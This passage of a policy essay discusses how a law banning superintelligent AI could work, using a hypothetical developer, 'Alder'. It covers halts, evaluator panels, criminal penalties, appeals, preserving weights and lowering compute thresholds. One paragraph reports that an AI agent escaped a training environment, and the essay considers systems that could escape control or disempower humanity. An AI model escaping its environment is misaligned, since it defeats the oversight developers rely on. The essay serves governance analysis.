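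It would be better to have evaluators inside Alder before anything goes wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called for developers to disclose their models' capabilities to outsiders. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, lists the obstacles Suleyman saw: finding a neutral third party, working out what the evaluators would do in practice, setting a start date and settling the details with regulators. OpenAI and Microsoft also needed neutral experts, but only ones that both companies would accept.

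### A halt, a decision and a review

Alder could finish training while the agency investigates. The October 2025 agreement is a warning, because a declaration by OpenAI would apparently have freed Microsoft from the compute thresholds before the panel had checked that claim. A ban needs to do the opposite and keep the restriction in place until somebody lifts it.

Alder can save the state of a training run and resume it later, so the main loss from a halt is time and idle equipment. If Alder rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a 60-day halt costs $432 million. If a system over the line would do $1 trillion of damage and the halt would prevent it, the halt is worthwhile when the chance that the system is over the line is more than about 1 in 2,300.

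Under the contract, by contrast, a mistaken finding of AGI would have cost Microsoft roughly what a mistaken refusal would have cost OpenAI, so it made sense to decide on the balance of probabilities. But arithmetic based on the $1 trillion figure could justify halting almost any large training run, because the figure is a guess and a higher guess would lower the standard of proof further. The law should therefore limit how long a halt can last, require the agency to publish its reasons, and perhaps compensate developers halted by mistake.

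OpenAI has given some evidence that a halt is feasible. According to Constantin, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said the competitive disadvantage was real. But OpenAI chose to pause and could resume whenever it liked.

After the halt, the panel has to decide whether the model is over the line. Suppose 40 models a year cross the compute threshold and one of them is over the line. The panel's tests catch 90% of the models that are over it and wrongly flag 10% of those that are not. On average, the tests flag 0.9 forbidden models and 3.9 legal ones a year, so a flagged model has only about a 19% chance of being forbidden. A flag is therefore a good reason for more testing, but it is far too weak to support a conviction.

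The law should therefore separate the decision to stop a developer from the decision to punish it. The agency, advised by the panel, could use a cautious standard to decide whether Alder may continue. A criminal court could decide much later whether anyone at Alder committed an offence, which prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A developer that risked those penalties by reporting its own system would keep quiet. The draft law could exempt a developer that reports promptly and stops, which would restore some of the incentive to report that OpenAI had under the contract.

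Alder would probably appeal. Courts hold private parties to an expert's answer because those parties agreed to accept it. Alder never agreed, so it would be entitled to a proper review by a judge. The work could still be divided as it was with a private panel, with the court respecting the experts' factual findings and deciding for itself what the law means. The US Supreme Court moved federal law in that direction in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), when it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Courts would then decide the meaning of "most cognitive work", which is another reason to write a schedule.

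Sanders and Casar want the new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, but that step should wait until the appeal is over. A court can lift a halt or refund a fine, but nobody can restore a system's weights after deleting every copy. The department could hold the weights in secure storage until the final judgment, though somebody could steal them. Microsoft and OpenAI never had to consider this problem, because a later payment can correct most financial mistakes.

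### Moving the threshold

Alder would return the next year with a training method that needed less compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁷ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two to catch the same ability, so somebody needs the power to lower it.

In the contracts, the two parties held that power and used it each time the money at stake had grown. This suggests that a threshold will come under the most pressure just when a developer is about to reach it. It does not show how a legislature would respond, because legislators, unlike the two companies, have voters to consider.

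The proposals differ on who should have the power to change the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it. That protects developers from a zealous official, but Congress would have to act almost every year to keep the threshold at the same level of ability. The European Commission can change its threshold by itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object. OpenAI expects the limits in its proposal to loosen over time but doesn't name anyone to loosen them.

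The draft law could make it easier to tighten the threshold than to relax it. The agency could lower the threshold by publishing its evidence, and the change would take effect after 60 days. Raising it would require a vote of the legislature. Alder would object that this would block progress if the fears turned out to be wrong, and it would have a point, since legislatures are slow to repeal restrictions even when the reasons for them have gone.

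### Three objections

Nobody ever invoked the AGI clause, and no board, panel or court ever applied its definition, so the clause cannot show how one would have ruled. It also offers no evidence about developers who hide what they have built. But the companies negotiated and redrafted it over seven years, with a great deal of money involved, and the lessons about drafting come from that process. Other lessons come from cases that people did decide, such as the Greek default and the Alexion milestones.

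Microsoft and OpenAI gave up their line at AGI because each could offer the other some certainty in return, not because they tried to apply it and failed. A legislature that fears a catastrophe has nobody who can offer it certainty, so it has less reason to make that trade. This weakens the opposite objection, that if two companies with excellent lawyers could not keep a line at AGI, nobody can keep one at superintelligence.

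Some legal lines that were difficult to draw have also lasted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals for any purpose it does not permit, and also lists particular substances for inspectors to monitor. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The broad ban still covered it, and the treaty's members added Novichok agents to the lists the next year. A ban on superintelligence could likewise combine a broad definition with a precise threshold. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because a laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a soil sample and there is no comparable test for superintelligence.

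Other critics think the worry about definitions is exaggerated, because courts routinely apply vague terms such as "reasonable", "negligent" and "obvious". Even criminal law contains questions of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the main US competition law was too vague for criminal cases. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on estimating correctly "some matter of degree".

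Holmes reached the opposite result a year later in *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914). Kentucky had made it a crime for companies to combine and sell above the "real value" of their goods, meaning the price in a fair market under normal conditions. The court struck the law down because it forced sellers to guess, at the risk of prosecution, what a price would have been in an imaginary market. A ban on systems that "could plausibly" escape control, or that have the ability to disempower humanity, looks more like Kentucky's law than the one in *Nash*, because a developer would have to guess what its system would do in circumstances that have never arisen. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by basing the crime on facts a developer can check beforehand, such as whether it is training above the threshold without permission or continuing after an order to stop. The agency would then use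 the broad definition only to decide whether to give permission.
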